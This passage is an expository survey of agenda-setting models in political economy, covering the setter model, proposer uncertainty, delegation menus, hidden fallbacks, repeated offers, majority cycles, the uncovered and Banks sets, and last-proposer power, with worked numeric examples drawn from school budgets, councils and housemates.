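Uncertainty about the voters can explain modest proposals without any appeal to fairness. Suppose the superintendent wants 180, the fallback is 40 and the voters' ideal is 100, but he can't be sure how they will vote. A proposal of 100 is certain to pass, one of 140 has a 78 per cent chance, and one of 160 has a 50 per cent chance. If his losses grow with the square of the outcome's distance from his ideal, as in Grosz and Milton's model, his best proposal is about 123, compared with 160 if he had perfect knowledge.

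A purely self-interested proposer has no reason to fear rejection if he can predict the vote, so fear of rejection is part of the same explanation. School boards do seem cautious. Grosz and Milton cite an earlier study of California bonds, by Balsdon, Brunner and Rueben, in which boards wanted more spending than voters did but avoided risk in their proposals. Oregon's administrators look less cautious, since they lost more than a third of their first votes in 1971, but they could hold several more elections that year.

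Repeated votes could also restrain a proposer. A town that votes on its school budget every year might reject one budget to get a smaller one the next year. In *Property Taxes and Politicians*, Barr and Dee (2016) studied more than 3,600 school-budget elections in New Jersey and found that a narrow rejection led to lower property taxes than a narrow approval.

There is less evidence that one year's refusal changes the next year's vote. Ehrenberg, Ehrenberg and colleagues found in *Why Do School District Budget Referenda Fail?* that a defeat in New York State made another defeat the following year neither more nor less likely. That doesn't rule out learning, since some boards may have asked for less while other towns grew more hostile, and these effects could have offset each other. Districts may also just ask the same question again after a defeat. In Wisconsin, just under half of the measures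 put to voters again passed, according to Wisconsin Policy Forum's *Voters approve majority of referenda even as retry efforts increase* (2025).

*Economic Incentives and Political Institutions* (Romer, Rosenthal and Munley, 1992) examined budget votes in 544 New York districts and found that large districts behaved more like budget-maximisers, while small ones proposed something close to what the median voter wanted. *Political Markets, Property Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending* (Stevens and Mason, 1996) found a similar pattern in Oregon between 1981 and 1986, where large districts used low fallbacks and the threat of closure to get more than voters wanted. But those districts also used state aid to replace local taxes, which doesn't fit the dollar-for-dollar increase of 1971.

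The evidence supports a weaker version of the setter model than the exact one. Proposers gain most when a no vote would close the schools, and they lose much of that advantage when it would keep last year's tax in place. Even with the threat of closure, Oregon's administrators seem to have gained only about half of what the exact model allows.

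## Hidden preferences, hidden options and repeated offers

Oregon's administrators often misjudged what voters would accept, and the voters seem to have been wrong about what would happen if they rejected a proposal. Economists have built versions of the setter model that include each kind of ignorance, and versions in which the proposer can try again after a rejection.

### Guessing what the chooser will accept

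Suppose again that the fallback is 40 and the superintendent wants 180. The mayor is now either frugal, with an ideal budget of 100, or generous, with an ideal budget of 130, and the superintendent doesn't know which. With symmetric losses, a frugal mayor accepts at most 160, as before. A generous mayor accepts up to 220, so she would accept 180.

If he can make only one offer, he can ask for 160, which either mayor would accept, or for 180, which leaves him with 40 if the mayor is frugal. Suppose he minds every missing dollar equally, so he cares only about the average result. If the chance of a generous mayor is *p*, asking for 180 brings him 40 + 140*p* on average. That is more than 160 only when *p* is above 6/7, or about 86 per cent. If his losses instead grow with the square of the distance from 180, asking for 180 is better only when *p* is above about 98 per cent.

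He may do better by offering two budgets, 80 and 180, and letting the mayor pick. A frugal mayor takes 80, which is only 20 below her ideal. For a generous mayor, both budgets are 50 away, and by the usual convention she takes the one he prefers. If the chance of a generous mayor is 85 per cent, the results are:

| Offer | Frugal mayor | Generous mayor | Average budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 160 | 160 | 160 |
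| 180 | refuses, 40 | 180 | 159 |
| 80 or 180 | 80 | 180 | 165 |

The single offer of 160 is better for him when the chance of a generous mayor is below 80 per cent, because frugal mayors would take the 80 too often.

His uncertainty helps a generous mayor if he makes the safe offer, and a frugal one if he offers the menu. If he knew which mayor he faced, he would get 160 from a frugal one and 180 from a generous one. The safe offer brings the budget 20 closer to a generous mayor's ideal and makes no difference to a frugal one. With the menu, a generous mayor gets 180, as she would if he knew her type, but a frugal one gets a budget 20 below her ideal instead of 60 above it.

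### When a menu leaves real discretion

Kartik and colleagues looked for the proposer's best menu when the chooser's ideal point could lie anywhere in a range. The proposer knows how likely each ideal point is and can commit to the menu, so he won't offer a different one after a refusal. They compared menus with every other procedure, including lotteries over outcomes, and found conditions under which a simple menu is the best he can do.

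Suppose the mayor's ideal budget is equally likely to be anywhere between 40 and 180, and the superintendent's losses grow with the square of the distance from 180. His best single offer is about 133, and the mayor has a one-in-three chance of refusing it. If he instead lets her choose any budget from 40 to 180, he still controls the menu, but she gets her ideal budget. The average budget then rises from about 102 to 110, and his average loss falls by 18 per cent.

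To see why the proposer doesn't leave out the middle of the range, suppose he removes every budget between 90 and 110. A mayor who wanted 95 now takes 90, and one who wanted 105 takes 110. The average stays the same, but the results are more spread out, which a cautious proposer dislikes. If low ideal budgets are more likely than high ones, the average falls too.

Kartik and colleagues call a menu of everything between the fallback and the proposer's ideal point *full delegation*. They prove that it is the proposer's best menu if, within that range, higher values of the chooser's ideal point are never more likely than lower ones, or if the proposer is sufficiently risk-averse. Both results require some chance that the chooser wants no change. If the superintendent instead knows that the mayor wants at least 60, he can leave out everything below 80, because even a mayor who wants 60 likes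 80 as much as the fallback.

At the other extreme, a proposer who cares only about the average result, and who thinks the chooser is more likely to have a high ideal point than a low one, offers only his own favourite. Between these cases, and for many common distributions such as the bell curve, his best menu contains everything from some minimum up to his ideal point. The chooser can then pick any option in that range, but her only other choice is to veto.

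The minimum rises as the proposer becomes more confident that the chooser agrees with him, so a likely ally gets less discretion. Theories of delegation that follow the economist Bengt Holmström usually predict the opposite. In those theories, a boss gives a subordinate freedom because the subordinate knows more, and gives more freedom to one who shares his aims. The proposer in veto bargaining learns nothing useful from the chooser's expertise and grants discretion only to avoid a refusal. In one of Kartik and colleagues' applications, a salesperson on commission shows wealthier customers a smaller range of products because he expects them to buy the expensive ones anyway.

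They also cite a 2007 bill that funded the Iraq War. Congress first passed a version with an April 2008 deadline for withdrawing American troops, and President George W. Bush vetoed it. The version that became law replaced the deadline with vague measures of progress that left him more discretion. This fits their model, but they acknowledge that legislatures also give executives discretion because executives know more, and the two motives are hard to separate in practice.

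A chooser can try to get a better offer by threatening a veto. In a model by Matthews that Kartik and colleagues discuss, she can send a message before the proposer makes a single offer. Choosers with low ideal points threaten a veto and get a compromise. The rest signal that they will agree, and they get the proposer's ideal point. The outcome is the same as if the proposer had offered a menu of two options.

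Under fairly general conditions, both sides do at least as well when the proposer offers every option above a minimum as when he offers only one. If he can offer only one compromise, lowering it gives him a worse result with every chooser who would have accepted the higher one. If he offers a range, choosers who prefer a higher point still pick it, so he can lower the minimum without getting a worse result with them.

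### A fallback that only the proposer knows

A superintendent usually knows better than the voters what a failed vote would do to the schools. Banks (1990), in *Monopoly Agenda Control and Asymmetric Information*, studied a proposer with this advantage. The voters know what the proposer wants and what he is proposing, but not the fallback. They can therefore treat the proposal as evidence about the fallback, and the proposer has to allow for this when he decides what to ask for.

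Suppose the mayor's ideal budget is known to be 100, and she thinks the fallback is equally likely to be 40 or 70. If she knew the fallback, she would accept up to 160 when it was 40 and up to 130 when it was 70. But she can't take a request for 160 as proof that the fallback is 40, because a superintendent whose fallback was 70 would then ask for 160 as well. If she learns nothing from the request, the fallback is on average 45 away from her ideal, and she accepts at most 145.

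If the fallback is 70, her veto hasn't protected her, because she has accepted a budget 45 away from her ideal when a refusal would have left her only 30 away. If the fallback is 40, she has done better than she would have with full information, and the superintendent has done worse. A more suspicious mayor may take any request above 130 as a sign that the fallback is 70, in which case the superintendent gets 130 whatever the fallback actually is.

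*Two-sided uncertainty in the monopoly agenda setter model* (Banks, 1993) presents a later model in which the proposer also doesn't know the voters' preferences. It has an equilibrium, a set of strategies from which neither side wants to depart, in which each fallback leads to a different proposal, so voters can work out the fallback from the proposal. This proposer asks for less and wins more often than one whose voters know the fallback from the start.

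Keeping the fallback secret doesn't help him in that equilibrium, because voters end up knowing it and he could have made the same modest proposal if they had known it all along. He asks for less because a larger request would make voters think the fallback is better than it is, and they would be more likely to refuse.

These results apply to voters who know they are uninformed and draw sensible conclusions from what the proposer does. Voters who are mistaken are easier to exploit. If Oregon's voters did overlook the state grants, they weren't treating the fallback as uncertain and had no reason to be suspicious of a large request.

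### A proposal that the chooser cannot read

In referendums, voters know roughly how the current policy works because they live under it, but many can't tell what the measure on the ballot would do. *Busy Voters, Agenda Control, and the Power of Information* (Lupia 1992) models voters who know the fallback but don't see the content of the proposal, and may not know what the proposer wants either.

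The proposer then has no reason to compromise, because a concession that voters can't see wins him no votes. So he proposes his own ideal point. Whether he wins depends on what voters believed beforehand. If the fallback is bad enough, they may vote for a proposal they would have rejected had they read it.

Hidden content can also hurt the proposer. Suppose the mayor knows that the superintendent wants 180 but can't read his proposal. The fallback is 40, and her ideal is 100. She assumes he has proposed 180, so she refuses. Both of them would prefer 150 to the fallback, but she wouldn't believe a promise to propose it, because he would gain by writing 180 instead. If she could have read the proposal, he would have got 160.

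Voters can still learn something from knowing that somebody paid to put a measure on the ballot. In California, sponsors whose initiatives qualified for the November 1988 ballot spent an average of $755,000 on qualifying. Suppose the fallback budget is 100, and qualifying costs a sponsor as much as moving the budget by 30 would be worth to him. Anyone who pays must want a budget below 70 or above 130. A voter whose ideal is 110 is 10 away from the fallback and at least 20 away from anything the sponsor would propose, so she can safely vote no. The same is true of every voter whose ideal is between 85 and 115, but the others still have to guess.

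Lupia tested this in laboratory elections. When voters learned nothing about the proposal, the option that a fully informed majority would have preferred won 22 of 40 elections. When they knew that the proposer had paid to enter, it won 69 of 80, close to the rate under full information, when it won 37 of 40. The share of individual votes consistent with the voter's interests rose much less, from 67 to 73 per cent, compared with 95 per cent under full information.

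Endorsements can also help voters. In the model, an endorser tells voters only whether the proposal lies to the left or the right of the fallback. A voter who already finds the current budget too high then knows to reject anything higher. In Lupia's exit poll on the insurance measures that Californians voted on in 1988, voters who knew the endorsements but couldn't answer questions about the details voted much like similar voters who could. However, the theoretical result assumes that the endorser knows everything and never misleads, and that voters know this.

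### Formal and real authority

The mayor knew she wanted 100 but couldn't get it because nobody would propose it. A company director may be able to order any project she likes but not know which one to choose. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over the decision.

Their model has a boss, a subordinate and at least three projects that look identical until somebody studies them. At least one project would be very bad for the boss, and at least one for the subordinate. The boss and the subordinate each choose how hard to study the projects, then learn either everything or nothing. If the boss learns everything, she picks her favourite project. If only the subordinate does, he recommends his own favourite and she approves it, because she would gain something from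 it on average, whereas picking another project blindly could be disastrous. If neither learns anything, they do nothing.

Suppose the boss's favourite project is worth 100 to her and the subordinate's favourite is worth 60 to her on average. She learns about the projects 25 per cent of the time, and he learns about them 80 per cent of the time. She makes the choice in 25 per cent of cases and approves his in 60 per cent, and nothing happens in the other 15. Her expected gain is 61, before subtracting anything for her own effort. If she is overloaded with other work and learns about the projects only 10 per cent of the time, he makes the choice in 72 per cent of cases, although her formal powers are the same.

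Studying the projects more carefully gives the boss more control, but it also discourages the subordinate. If she is informed half the time, he gets his way less often and has less reason to investigate. If his chance of learning about the projects then falls from 80 to 40 per cent, her expected gain is 62, hardly more than before, and she is working much harder. Aghion and Tirole conclude that a boss may sometimes do better to give up the formal right to decide, because a subordinate whom nobody can overrule has more reason to look for good projects.

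Lack of time can have the same effect as overload. They observe that outside members of a thesis jury who don't get involved until the thesis arrives usually have to accept it. Having several superiors can also increase a subordinate's real authority, since no single superior gets the full benefit of checking the subordinate's work.

The subordinate's power is limited by how much he and the boss agree. She approves his recommendation without reading it because she expects to gain from it. If his favourite projects were on average worse for her than doing nothing, she would refuse them, and being better informed would no longer be enough for him to get a project approved.

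### Coming back with another offer

If the superintendent knows the frugal mayor's ideal point, and only he can make offers, she gains nothing by refusing 160 and waiting for a better offer. Suppose 120 is the best offer she can ever hope for. Because delay leaves her worse off, she would accept slightly more than 120 today, so he never has to go as low as 120. The same argument applies to the next best offer, and the one after that, until he is back at 160. Ali and colleagues credit Primo's *Rethinking Political Bargaining* (2002) with showing that repeated bargaining has only one equilibrium outcome when the proposer knows the chooser's preferences.

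Ali and colleagues studied what happens when the superintendent doesn't know the mayor's preferences. He again thinks there is an 85 per cent chance that she is generous. If he opens with 180 and she refuses, he concludes that she is probably frugal and drops to 160. A generous mayor who expects this will refuse 180 too. If both sides are patient, meaning they mind a short delay very little, he has to come down to 160 almost at once. Economists know the problem from Ronald Coase's work on monopolists who sell durable goods. Customers who expect the price to fall will wait, so the monopolist can't keep it high.

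The superintendent can avoid this by starting low. He first offers slightly less than 80, which a frugal mayor accepts. A generous mayor refuses, because she would rather have 180 soon than this budget now. If the mayor refuses, he knows she is generous, so he offers 180 from then on. He has no reason to lower that offer, since a frugal mayor would already have accepted the first one. A frugal mayor can't gain by pretending to be generous, because he would then offer her only 180, which she likes less than the fallback.

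Ali and colleagues call this *leapfrogging*. It brings the superintendent about 165 on average, the same as the menu of 80 and 180. It works because a generous mayor dislikes a budget of 80. A shop could not do the same with prices, because customers willing to pay a lot would also take the low opening price. If the superintendent is more than about 89 per cent sure that the mayor is generous, he is too tempted to open with 180, and he makes the low offer later, if at all. When both sides are patient, his average result is still close to what the menu would bring him.

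In this example, he could get even more, about 171, if he could commit to demanding 180 for a long time and then dropping to 160. A generous mayor would accept 180 at once rather than wait, and a frugal one would hold out for 160. But once she refused 180, he would know she was frugal and have no reason to keep them both waiting.

Ali and colleagues reach a stronger result for a chooser whose ideal point can lie anywhere in a range and whose losses grow with the square of the distance from that point. When the proposer's best menu contains everything above some minimum, he could not do better than that menu by committing to a whole series of offers. In such cases, if an equilibrium exists and both sides are patient, there is one in which he gets almost as much without any commitment.

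But they may end up in another equilibrium, in which he starts with a high demand and concedes quickly in small steps, and the mayor gets roughly her ideal budget unless it is extreme. The same people with the same preferences can reach either equilibrium, depending on what each expects the other to do after a refusal. Ali and colleagues interpret these expectations as norms of bargaining. Under a norm that is unfavourable to the proposer, being able to make many offers may leave him worse off than being able to make only one.

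Norms don't always matter. In the earlier example, every ideal budget from 40 to 180 was equally likely, and the superintendent's losses grew with the square of the distance. His best menu there contained the whole range. Every equilibrium of the repeated game therefore gives him about as much as that menu would, so the mayor gets roughly the budget she wants. Both sides do better on average than with the single offer of 133.

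It isn't clear which pattern real proposers follow. Political scientists had predicted that Congress would make concessions when it passed a vetoed bill again. Ali and colleagues warn against assuming this, because a proposer who leapfrogs asks for more after a refusal. Most of the Oregon districts that lost their first vote neither made concessions nor asked for more. But they may have faced different voters the second time, while the chooser in the model stays the same.

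### Whose ignorance helps whom

| What is hidden | Who doesn't know it | Who tends to gain |
|---|---|---|
| The chooser's ideal point | Proposer | The chooser, though a proposer who leapfrogs can limit her gain |
| The fallback | Chooser | The proposer if she is mistaken about it; often the chooser if she knows she is uncertain and distrusts large requests |
| The content of the proposal | Chooser | The proposer if she expects something better than the fallback; neither side if she refuses an offer that would have suited both |
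| The merits of the available options | Chooser | Whoever advises her, as long as his favourites are worth having for her too |

A chooser thus has good reason to keep her preferences to herself. In Kartik and colleagues' example of the salesperson, every customer does at least as well when nobody discloses anything as when everybody discloses everything. But some customers may gain by disclosing their preferences. If few customers want cheap products, the salesperson may show everyone only the most expensive product. When those few tell him what they want and can prove it, he shows them the cheaper range, and the others are no worse off.

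## Majority cycles and the power to order the votes

A group that decides by majority may have no settled preference, unlike the mayor, who always knew what she wanted even when the superintendent didn't. The group's majorities can cycle, as the three housemates' did over their repairs. A proposer who controls the order of the votes can use such cycles to move the group much further than any single offer would.

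### Why one issue is stable and two are not

The Scottish economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that an odd number of voters with single-peaked preferences on a line always have a stable majority winner, which is the median voter's ideal point. When the superintendent faced five voters, the median voter wanted 100. Any higher budget loses to 100 because she and the two voters who want less vote against it, and any lower budget loses because she and the two who want more vote against that. An option that beats every other one in a head-to-head vote is a *Condorcet winner*. If voters are sincere and somebody proposes 100, it wins whatever the order of the votes.

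With two issues, each voter's ideal point is a point on a plane. Suppose every voter prefers whichever policy is closer to his or her own point, and no two voters share one. According to a theorem by Charles Plott (1967), a policy is unbeaten only if it is one voter's ideal point and all the other voters can be paired so that the two in each pair lie in exactly opposite directions from it. *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting* (Miller 2014) explains the theorem for this case. Four voters at the points of a compass with a fifth in the middle satisfy this condition. Any move away from the middle can please at most one voter from each pair, and the fifth voter always opposes it. If one of the four is slightly out of line, some majority will prefer another policy to the one in the middle.

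For three voters, Plott's condition means that all three ideal points lie on a straight line. Real disagreements about two issues will hardly ever meet this condition.

### Three votes that leave everyone worse off

Suppose a town council has three members, Adams, Brown and Clark, who must decide how much to change spending on schools and roads. A policy of (2, 1) means 2 million more for schools and 1 million more for roads. Adams wants (0, 0), Brown wants (4, 0) and Clark wants (2, 3). The draft budget is (2, 1), and the members vote sincerely on whatever the town clerk proposes.

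The clerk draws a line through Adams's and Brown's ideal points and reflects the draft across it, which gives (2, −1). Both members are as far from the reflection as from the draft. If she proposes a point just short of the reflection, each of them gains slightly, and together they outvote Clark. She then reflects the new policy across the line through Brown's and Clark's points, and the result across the line through Clark's and Adams's.

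| | Policy | Distance from Adams | From Brown | From Clark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | (2, 1) | 2.24 | 2.24 | 2.00 |
| After vote 1 | (2, −1) | 2.24 | 2.24 | 4.00 |
| After vote 2 | (5.69, 1.46) | 5.88 | 2.24 | 4.00 |
| After vote 3 | (−0.84, 5.82) | 5.88 | 7.57 | 4.00 |

The figures are for exact reflections, and the actual proposals fall slightly short of them. In each vote, two members gain almost nothing and the third loses a lot. After three votes, the council has cut school spending, which no member wanted, and raised road spending by nearly twice as much as Clark wanted, even though Clark wanted the largest increase. All three members prefer the draft to this result.

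Suppose the clerk's ideal is (0, 6). If she had proposed it against the draft, all three would have voted against it. Against (−0.84, 5.82), it wins the votes of Brown and Clark, so she can get her ideal with a fourth vote.

### How the path reaches any target

Three more reflections take the policy to (−2.26, 11.22). If the clerk keeps going round the triangle, every six votes add another 10.2 million to road spending and take another 4.3 million from schools, without limit.

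The same thing happens with more voters. A *median line* has no more than half of the ideal points on either side. The three sides of the council's triangle are median lines. If the number of voters is odd, then for any median line that doesn't pass through the current policy, a majority prefers a point just short of the policy's reflection in that line to the policy itself.

Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989), in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*, analyse these paths with the *yolk*, the smallest circle that touches or crosses every median line. The council's yolk is the circle inside the triangle that touches all three sides. Its radius is 1.07 and its centre is at (2, 1.07), very close to the draft.

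Unless some policy is unbeaten, at least three median lines touch the edge of the yolk. Wherever the policy is, it lies on the same side of at least one of these lines as the centre of the yolk. Its reflection across that line is on the other side, and so is further from the centre. A majority will therefore always support some move outward.

Moving policy back toward the centre is easier, because any policy beats every other policy that lies more than two yolk radii further from the centre. To reach a given target, the clerk can push the policy outward until it is more than two yolk radii further from the centre than the target, and then propose the target.

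McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, proved the general result for voters who judge policies by their distance from the voter's own ideal. If there are two or more issues and every policy loses to some other, a single majority cycle covers the whole space. A finite series of proposals then leads from any policy to any other, each beating the one before.

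McKelvey's *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (1979) relaxed the assumption about distance. It requires only that voters' preferences change continuously with the policy and that no two voters' preferences coincide locally. Such a path then joins almost any two policies. As in the council, it can end at a policy that every voter likes less than another available one.

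Norman Schofield's 1978 theorem, which people often confuse with McKelvey's, requires policy to move continuously rather than in jumps. Voters have smooth preferences, and a majority must favour the direction of movement at every moment. If no line through a point has all the majority-supported directions on one side, small steps in those directions can together move the policy in any direction.

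In the council, this is true only inside the triangle. Outside it, one member's ideal point lies between the other two as seen from the current policy, and every small step that wins two votes moves the policy closer to that member. The clerk got out of the triangle only by jumping over its sides. In Miller's general version for two issues, a continuous path essentially has to stay among policies that can't be changed without making somebody worse off. With more issues, this barrier generally disappears.

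### What McKelvey did not predict

McKelvey proved that these paths exist, but he did not show that majorities will follow them or that we should expect constant disorder in legislatures. To explain why legislatures look fairly stable, we have to study their committees and rules.

Somebody has to find the path and have the power to propose every step. Feld and colleagues list further conditions. The proposer must know everybody's preferences, and voters must support a proposal even if they like it only slightly better than the current policy. Voters must also vote sincerely, or at least be unable to foresee the later proposals. There must be no limit on the number of proposals or on how much they differ. The current policy must be one of the options in the first vote.

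British and American parliamentary procedure normally puts the current policy in the last vote instead. Any new policy then has to beat it directly, so a proposer can do no better than make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. Under that rule, the closest the clerk could get to her ideal is about (0.15, 2.23), which is 3.8 million away.

The size of the yolk also limits the clerk, because no vote can move the policy outward by more than two radii. Suppose that Clark wants (2, 0.1), so that the three ideal points lie almost on a line. The yolk's radius is then only 0.05, and the clerk needs at least 50 votes to move the policy 5 million away from the centre. McKelvey's theorem still applies, but the council probably wouldn't hold that many votes. Feld and colleagues expect the yolk to be small relative to the spread of ideal points when there are many voters.

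A path that moves policy a long way in few votes also has to jump back and forth across the centre, which a norm against drastic proposals would prevent. In one of Feld and colleagues' calculations, the yolk has a radius of 1 unit and no proposal may lie more than 6 units from the current policy. At 10 units from the centre, one vote can move the policy outward by at most 0.6 units, and at 30 units, by at most 0.2. Moving towards the centre is far easier, since a proposer can reach any policy closer to the centre than the current one in at most two votes.

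### Voters who foresee the list

Voters who know the whole list of proposals in advance can work out where each vote leads. Adding a fourth job to the housemates example shows how much this protects them. The landlord's brother offers to install the same boiler as before, but for more money. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022) uses an example with the same pattern of preferences.

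| | Likes best | Second | Third | Likes least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | boiler | brother's boiler | roof | windows |
| Ben | roof | windows | boiler | brother's boiler |
| Cleo | windows | boiler | brother's boiler | roof |

The housemates have provisionally settled on the ordinary boiler. The landlord, who can't vote but makes all the proposals, likes his brother's boiler best, then the roof, then the windows. He likes the ordinary boiler least because his brother would lose the work.

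If the housemates vote sincerely, he proposes the windows, the roof and his brother's boiler, in that order. Each proposal beats the one before, so the housemates end up paying more for the boiler they had already chosen.

If he announces the same list to strategic voters, they work backwards from the last vote. Ben and Cleo prefer the windows to both boilers, so they get the windows through the first vote and keep them to the end. The landlord can do slightly better with a list that puts the roof first and the windows second. The windows would beat the ordinary boiler in the second vote but lose to the roof. The first vote is therefore in effect between the roof and the windows, and Ana and Ben vote for the roof.

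He cannot get his brother's boiler with any announced list. Only the windows beat the ordinary boiler, so he needs them on the list at a point where they could still win, but then they could also beat his brother's boiler.

Political scientists say that one option *covers* another if it beats both that option and everything that option beats. The ordinary boiler covers the brother's boiler because it beats both the brother's boiler and the roof, which is the only option the brother's boiler beats. The *uncovered set* contains every option that no other option covers, which here means the ordinary boiler, the roof and the windows.

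Nicholas Miller introduced the uncovered set in 1980, for an odd number of voters who are never indifferent between two options, as he recalls in *Alternate Definitions of the Covering Relation* (2006). For every other option, an uncovered option either beats it directly or beats something that does. The roof, for example, doesn't beat the ordinary boiler, but it beats the windows, which beat that boiler.

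Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast showed in 1984 that when the list is announced and voters are strategic, the proposer can get any outcome except those the starting option covers. If his target beats the starting option, one vote between the two is enough. Otherwise he finds an option that beats the starting one and loses to the target, and puts it last, as the landlord did with the windows.

This always rules out an outcome that everyone likes less than the starting policy. Anybody who prefers that outcome to a third policy must also prefer the starting policy to the third, so the starting policy covers the outcome. The clerk therefore can't bring strategic councillors from (2, 1) to (0, 6) with an announced list. The outcome also can't lie more than four yolk radii further from the yolk's centre than the starting policy does. For the council, that limit is about 4.35 from the centre,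 and (0, 6) is 5.32 away.

Scholars disagree somewhat about how tight these limits are. Shepsle and Weingast's examples suggested that a proposer could still get close to what he wanted. Feld and colleagues reply that those examples had only three voters, and that the limits would be tighter in a larger group with a relatively small yolk.

### The Banks set

The landlord could leave jobs off his list, but some chairs must put every option to a vote and can choose only the order. In *Sophisticated Voting Outcomes and Agenda Control* (1985), Banks worked out exactly which options can win under that constraint when voters are strategic.

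He used *chains*, which are sets of options that majorities rank without a cycle. The top option in a chain beats all the rest, the second beats all except the top one, and so on. An option belongs to what others later named the *Banks set* if it heads a chain and no option outside that chain beats everything in it. Strategic voters will choose an option under some order of votes if and only if it belongs to this set.

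Every option in the Banks set is uncovered, but an uncovered option can fall outside it. Banks gave an example with nine options, and a simpler one with seven works in the same way:

| Option | What it beats among the others |
|---|---|
| P | Q1, Q2, Q3 |
| Q1 | Q2, R1 |
| Q2 | Q3, R2 |
| Q3 | Q1, R3 |
| R1 | P, Q2, Q3 |
| R2 | P, Q1, Q3 |
| R3 | P, Q1, Q2 |

P is uncovered because it beats each Q directly, and each R loses to a Q that P beats. But a chair who wants P to win has to keep all three Rs from replacing it at the head of the chain. Only Q1 can stop R1, only Q2 can stop R2, and only Q3 can stop R3. The three Qs form a cycle, so no chain can contain them all. If Q3 is missing, for example, R3 beats P and everything else in the chain. P therefore can't win under any order if voters look ahead, whatever the results among R1, R2 and R3.

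When there is no Condorcet winner, the Banks set always contains at least three options. A chair who controls only the order of the votes therefore still has some choice over the outcome, and may well be able to get one option passed even though a majority prefers another.

### A landlord who decides as he goes

An announced list commits the landlord to proposals he may no longer want to make when their turn comes. It also lets the housemates know what he will do if they refuse. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues assume instead that the proposer decides on each proposal after seeing the result of the previous vote. The proposer can't make binding promises, and the voters are strategic and know how many votes remain.

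In the last vote, he proposes his favourite among the jobs that would beat whatever is then in place. Everyone can foresee this, so they also know how the second-to-last vote will go, and so on back to the first.

| In place now | Result with one vote left | With two left | With three left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boiler | windows | roof | brother's boiler |
| Windows | roof | brother's boiler | brother's boiler |
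| Roof | brother's boiler | brother's boiler | brother's boiler |
| Brother's boiler | brother's boiler | brother's boiler | brother's boiler |

With three votes left, the landlord proposes the windows. If they pass, the house will end up with his brother's boiler. If they fail, it will get the roof. Ana and Cleo prefer the brother's boiler to the roof, so both vote for the windows, although Ana likes them least of the four jobs. The landlord then proposes the roof and finally his brother's boiler, and Ana and Cleo approve both for the same reason.

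These are the same proposals that worked on sincere voters, but Ana and Cleo now vote for them because they foresee the result. All three housemates would be happier with the ordinary boiler, but they can't keep it. If it were still in place at the last vote, the landlord would propose the windows, and Ben and Cleo would accept. The housemates could keep the boiler only by binding themselves in advance to reject the windows, even though Ben and Cleo would want to accept.

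The result depends on a condition that Ali, Bernheim and colleagues call *manipulability*, which means that for every policy except the proposer's favourite, there is another that both he and a majority prefer. When the number of options is finite and nobody is indifferent between any two of them, the proposer gets his favourite from every starting point if and only if this condition holds and there are enough rounds of voting. If the condition holds and there are n options, n − 1 rounds are always enough.

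When the condition fails, being free to choose each proposal late can hurt the proposer. Suppose instead that the roof beats every other job, the brother's boiler beats the windows, and the windows beat the ordinary boiler. If the ordinary boiler were still in place at the last vote, the landlord would propose the roof, since nothing he likes better could pass. Voters who know this won't accept any earlier proposal that leads to his brother's boiler. But if he could commit to a list, he would offer his brother's boiler first and the windows second, and leave the roof off. A majority would then accept his brother's boiler, because refusing it would lead to the windows.

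### Adding issues and money

The council's budget fails the condition too. A clerk who chooses each proposal as she goes can take strategic councillors to about (1.53, 3.70), but no further. That policy lies on the straight line from her ideal point through Clark's to Brown's. Anything closer to her ideal point is further from both of theirs, and she can't win a vote without at least one of them. With two issues, the condition fails whenever the proposer's ideal point lies outside the area enclosed by the voters' ideal points.

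With three or more issues, and voters who judge policies by distance from their own ideals, the condition almost always holds. A clerk with two contentious issues can therefore gain by adding a third to the package, even one the council has already settled the way she likes. Given enough votes, she ends up at or very near her ideal on all three, even when the voters nearly agree with one another and she is far from all of them. An announced list would give her very little then, because strategic voters who nearly agree would keep the outcome close to the starting policy. However, the theorem doesn't guarantee that a handful of votes would be enough.

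A proposer can get what she wants in fewer votes when the group is dividing money. Suppose that three members each have a third of a fund, and the proposer wants all of it. With one vote left, she can take one member's share by giving the other two a few cents each. With two votes left, she can take a second share the same way, and with three she can take the last. Three votes are enough under any rule that requires no more than a two-thirds majority. Only a rule that gives some member a veto prevents this.

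### The power of the last word

The landlord and the clerk make every proposal. In *The Power of the Last Word in Legislative Policy Making*, Bernheim, Rangel and Rayo (2006) study a legislature whose members take turns making proposals, and find that making the last one can be enough to control the outcome.

Suppose five members each have a pet project. A project is worth 4 to its sponsor and costs each member about 1, so it costs the group more than it is worth. A policy is any list of projects, and a proposal needs three votes to pass. Everyone knows who will make the last proposal.

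Whatever is in place before the last round, the last proposer will include her own project, plus at most two others to win the votes she needs. The earlier rounds can therefore decide only which projects, if any, accompany hers. At least two members will pay for the final package without having a project in it. They would rather pay for one project than for two or three, and the last proposer would also rather have hers alone. Together they are a majority, so her project alone is a Condorcet winner among the outcomes still possible.

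Bernheim and colleagues prove that the last proposer's preferred option wins if at least four of the five members get a turn to propose, or if the last proposer also had an earlier turn. She gains 3, and the other four lose 1 each. Giving more members a turn therefore helps her, although it looks like a way of sharing power. In large groups, the last proposer almost certainly gets her way even if members know little in advance about who will propose when.

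Sharing out the proposals has a different effect when one option beats all the others. If a majority of the members get a turn to propose, that option wins, whoever goes last. A single proposer could block it by never proposing it, as the superintendent did with the median voter's budget.

### Which assumptions matter

Strategic voting protects a group only under certain rules. If the proposer has to announce the whole list before voting begins, voters who look ahead can avoid any outcome that the starting policy covers. If he can respond to each vote, those voters accept his proposals because they know what he would do if they refused.

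All these models assume that the participants know one another's preferences. A landlord who wasn't sure whether Cleo preferred his brother's boiler to the roof might not get past the second vote. Strategic voters also need to predict each other's behaviour several rounds ahead, which is hard for three housemates and harder for a large assembly.

The results for proposers who decide as they go also depend on there being a deadline. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues think this is realistic for decisions such as a budget for a particular year, because the year eventually begins. They contrast their result with earlier models, by Diermeier and Fong and by Anesi and Seidmann, in which a group can reopen a decision for ever and a single proposer has much less power. In those models, a member who helps the proposer take a colleague's share today may lose their own next, so members have a reason to protect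 each other. A proposer would therefore want several rounds followed by a firm deadline, and has good reason to create one if none exists naturally.

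## Committees that control what reaches a vote

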